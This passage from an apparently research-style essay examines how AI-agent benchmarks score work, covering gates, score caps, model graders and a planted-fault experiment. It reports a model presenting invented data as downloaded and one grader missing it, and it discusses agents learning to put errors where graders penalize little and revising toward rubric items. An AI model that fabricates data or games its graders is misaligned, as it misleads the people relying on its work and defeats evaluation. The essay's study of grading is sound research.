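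But every method gives the same score to a cost of £6.00 and a cost of £6.42. A cost of £6.00 reverses the comparison with the carrier's £6.20, while £6.42 is a penny out and changes nothing. The fault is in the check, which requires the exact cost. If it tested whether the cost is on the correct side of £6.20, the last memo would score 100 under every method. Because a gate makes one check decisive, its reliability depends on how that check is worded.

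Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, uses gates to test whether models notice what kind of problem they have been given. Each of the 223 tasks has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones. If any mandatory criterion fails, the score is zero. Otherwise:

score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

Here g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the answer meets. An answer that meets every mandatory criterion, three good-to-have ones and two ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.71.

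In one task, a manager wants a performance plan for a disruptive engineer who once sued a former employer. If the plan sets a goal that depends on colleagues, such as taking part in code reviews, the engineer could later tell a court that those colleagues refused to cooperate. A plan with even one such goal scores zero, because that weakness may lose the company the case.

Maloo chose the mandatory criteria by asking whether a non-specialist who relied on the answer would "be led astray". This is close to the reasonable-user test, closer than a general standard of quality would be. Requiring answers to meet every mandatory criterion also changes the results a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models tested, did so on only 27.9 per cent of tasks. On the tasks where it scored zero, it still met about 60 per cent of the good-to-have criteria, so averaging the criteria would have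 given it credit for competent work on the wrong problem.

However, one mandatory criterion in each *KWBench* task covers simple facts from the files, such as stated figures and the names of the people involved. A model could therefore score zero for missing a fact that doesn't affect the decision. *KWBench* has no human results, so it is unclear how often a competent professional would meet every mandatory criterion.

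### Gates for financial models

A gate is easier to justify when a fault makes the rest of the work unusable. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GAUGE, a benchmark in which agents build spreadsheets that value companies. It grades up to 56 features of each spreadsheet and averages the results. One spreadsheet passed 96 per cent of its checks, but its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years. Since assets must equal liabilities plus equity, the model had an error in every year. Averaging alone would have given the spreadsheet 60 out of 100.

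GAUGE has eight gates for such failures. Each one caps the score, so the spreadsheet scored 40 instead of zero. The lowest cap, 35, applies when a forecast uses information from after the date on which the agent is supposed to be working. Cash flows that don't match the balance sheet cap the score at 45, and a citation to a nonexistent cell caps it at 50.

These gates apply regardless of what anyone will decide using the work. An imbalance of 0.2 per cent of assets triggers the same ceiling as one of 20 per cent. A reader who wants only the sales forecast may not care about either, though either is still a reason to doubt the rest of the spreadsheet.

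Evidence also suggests that some triggered gates are not material. When 12 senior analysts did the same tasks, they triggered gates in 17 per cent of their attempts, compared with 10 per cent for Claude Fable 5, the best agent tested. But the analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100 and the agent 53.4. Lu and colleagues explain that the gates depend on following a set layout exactly, which software does better than people. The first version of their citation gate was triggered in 77 per cent of runs because it required every number in the accompanying memo to appear in a separate file of assumptions, and a memo naturally includes results as well as assumptions.

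GAUGE deals more carefully with differences of judgement. Lu and colleagues compared spreadsheets that different professionals had built for the same company. The discount rates, which convert future cash into today's value, were within half a percentage point of each other in only 13 per cent of comparisons. GAUGE therefore accepts any rate in a range taken from professional practice, since a rate that differs from one analyst's isn't necessarily wrong. But the choice of rate within that range can still determine whether a share looks cheap or expensive.

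*Everyday Bench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on everyday tasks such as shopping and planning trips. It scores each part of a deliverable from 1 to 5. To pass, the deliverable needs a weighted average of at least 85 per cent and no part below 3. A single failed check, such as a cited page that won't load, doesn't automatically fail the deliverable, because it may matter little to the whole. The model that grades the work decides how much the failure should count. This avoids many false alarms but makes the result depend on that model's judgement.

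### Severity scores from a model

Some researchers have a model assign the severity directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a low-severity breach of a rule has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and only the worst breach in each task counts. The safety score is then:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach × average weight of those breaches)

An agent that destroys records in 1 per cent of its tasks, a high-severity breach, gets the same safety score (0.99) as one that commits a low-severity breach in 4 per cent. A company would probably much prefer the second agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average and can hide them too. A principal should also ask for the number of high-severity breaches.

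Finding errors and ranking them are different skills. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested model graders on execution traces in which people had already marked 281 errors as low, medium or high impact. A group of graders, each looking for one kind of problem, found 95 per cent of the errors, while a single general grader found at most 54.8 per cent. This is good evidence for dividing up the search, but it doesn't show that the models could have assigned the impact labels. A principal with only half an hour to review the errors needs them listed in order of importance.

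On several tests, model graders agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *GDPval*, the model agrees with people 66 per cent of the time, and people agree with each other 71 per cent of the time. For the parts of GAUGE that a model grades, the figures are 86.7 and 89.4 per cent. In *EverydayBench*, agreement beyond chance is 0.628 between the model and people and 0.642 between people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models are therefore reasonable substitutes for the human graders, but both may overlook the same errors, and finding out what a grader misses requires adding errors to the work deliberately.

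### Seven planted faults

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) reports experiments run in November 2026. In the main one, seven models wrote complete data projects and graded each other's work against a list of 26 items worth 108 points. Alexander then took one earthquake project that ran correctly and had a high score, and made seven copies with one fault in each. Each of the seven models graded the original and every copy three times.

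| Fault | Average score | Largest fall from any one grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | |
| Invented data, described as downloaded | 14% | 100 points |
| Adjustment for latitude missing from the analysis, though the paper claims it | 90% | 15 points |
| Wrong headline result | 92% | 6 points |
| Tests that check nothing | 92% | 5 points |
| Wrong source named for the data | 93% | 7 points |
| Paper claims to estimate a cause, but the analysis finds only an association | 93% | 6 points |
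| Broken reference to a table | 95% | 3 points |

A wrong headline result therefore lowered the score by three points on average. A drop this small would be hard to notice in practice, because one grader's three scores for the same project typically differed by almost four points in the main experiment. The average of 21 gradings varies less, so the graders as a group probably did respond to the error. But three of the seven graders, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the copy exactly the same average as the original.

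The points available explain part of this. The results section is worth 10 points, the abstract 4 and the title 2, so a grader that withheld all 16 would lower the score by only 15 percentage points. An appendix about surveys or sampling is worth as much as the results section. That weighting may be sensible for the university course the list comes from, because students need to practise many skills, but it would be strange for an insurer using the project to set premiums.

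Invented data had such a large effect because the grading instructions explicitly give zero to any project that uses them. Six graders applied this rule every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the fault and gave the copy with invented data 100 per cent every time, as it did every other copy, so the average of 14 comes entirely from its scores.

The same instructions also require a score of zero for any sign that the work is a class paper. A reader who wants to know about earthquakes would care about invented data but have little reason to mind that a student wrote the paper. The graders may have responded severely to invented data only because they were following the rule, so their response is weak evidence that they understood how serious the fault was. Grading the same copy again without the rule would help separate the two explanations.

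It is also unclear whether the graders thought the wrong headline was minor or never noticed it. They received the project's code and text and a record of whether each script ran, but not the finished paper or its charts. If the correct result appeared only after someone ran the code, the graders had nothing to compare the headline with. A grader that can't see the error needs the finished paper and the results, while one that sees it and takes off two points needs better instructions about what matters.

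Neither the list nor the instructions specify a decision, so a grader has no basis for treating the headline as more important than its share of the points. If the instructions had specified a figure above which an insurer would raise its premiums, a grader could have checked whether the missing latitude adjustment put the result on the wrong side of that figure.

Grading the same copy 21 times reduces the noise in its score, but one project can't show how graders treat such faults in other subjects or other kinds of analysis. A wrong headline might be obvious, for example, in a project that repeats the correct figure five times. Each fault was also tested in only one size. A stronger experiment would use many projects, state a decision for each, and plant the same kind of error in two sizes, one that reverses the decision and one that doesn't. A grader that can recognise materiality should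 give the two copies clearly different scores.

### What an agent might learn from its graders

Developers also use automated grades to train agents, so an agent might learn, without any intention to deceive, to leave its errors where the grader treats them as minor. In the bakery example, a plain average gives 10 points for correcting the cost and 10 for correcting each small slip. If recalculating the cost takes longer than fixing a slip, an agent with limited time scores higher by fixing slips, and training would reward that habit.

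The closest evidence from training comes from GAUGE, in which Lu and colleagues trained a model on 146 selected runs and tested it on different companies. Its valuation score rose by 8.4 points, its assumptions score fell by 4.9, and its overall score hardly changed. The gains were mostly in figures that GAUGE compares with a professional range. This fits the idea that training can teach a model which numbers look acceptable without teaching it how to justify them. But it doesn't show errors moving to where they are penalized less, because the assumptions also counted towards the score.

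Alexander's main experiment offers some evidence from revision instead of training. The writing models revised their projects twice after receiving their scores and the grader's comments. The average score rose from 59 to 76 per cent, though Alexander warns that the revisions may have targeted the listed items instead of improving the underlying work.

The heaviest penalties seemed to help. The number of projects with a zero under the overall rules fell from 24 to 8 after the first revision and to 5 after the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 often began by presenting invented data as real. Other graders gave its final projects an average of 45 per cent when it revised with feedback and 8 per cent when it revised without. An explicit penalty can therefore draw a model's attention to a material error, at least when the feedback identifies the broken rule.

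But in seven of Haiku's 21 final projects, the script still used typed-in values as its data, or would fall back on them if the download failed. Only five final projects by any writer received a zero, so at least two of those seven did not. If the typed values were invented, the fault had persisted in a form that the graders didn't catch. That pattern would be a concern in training, but it could also have occurred because Haiku failed to download the data and the grader was careless.

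Gates reduce the incentive to polish the rest of the work instead of fixing a material error, but they can make training harder. If most attempts score zero, as they did for every model in *KWBench*, the scores don't show which attempts nearly succeeded and which failed completely. A ceiling like GAUGE's preserves some of that information, and if it is low enough, polish still can't make up for the error.

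A direct test would be to train two copies of the same agent on the same tasks, scoring one with a plain average and the other with a gate tied to a stated decision. Experts who had not seen either scoring scheme could then look for errors in new deliverables and judge which ones would change the decision. If the agent trained on the average made fewer errors overall but more that would change the decision, that would be good evidence that its training had taught it to make the errors that matter most.
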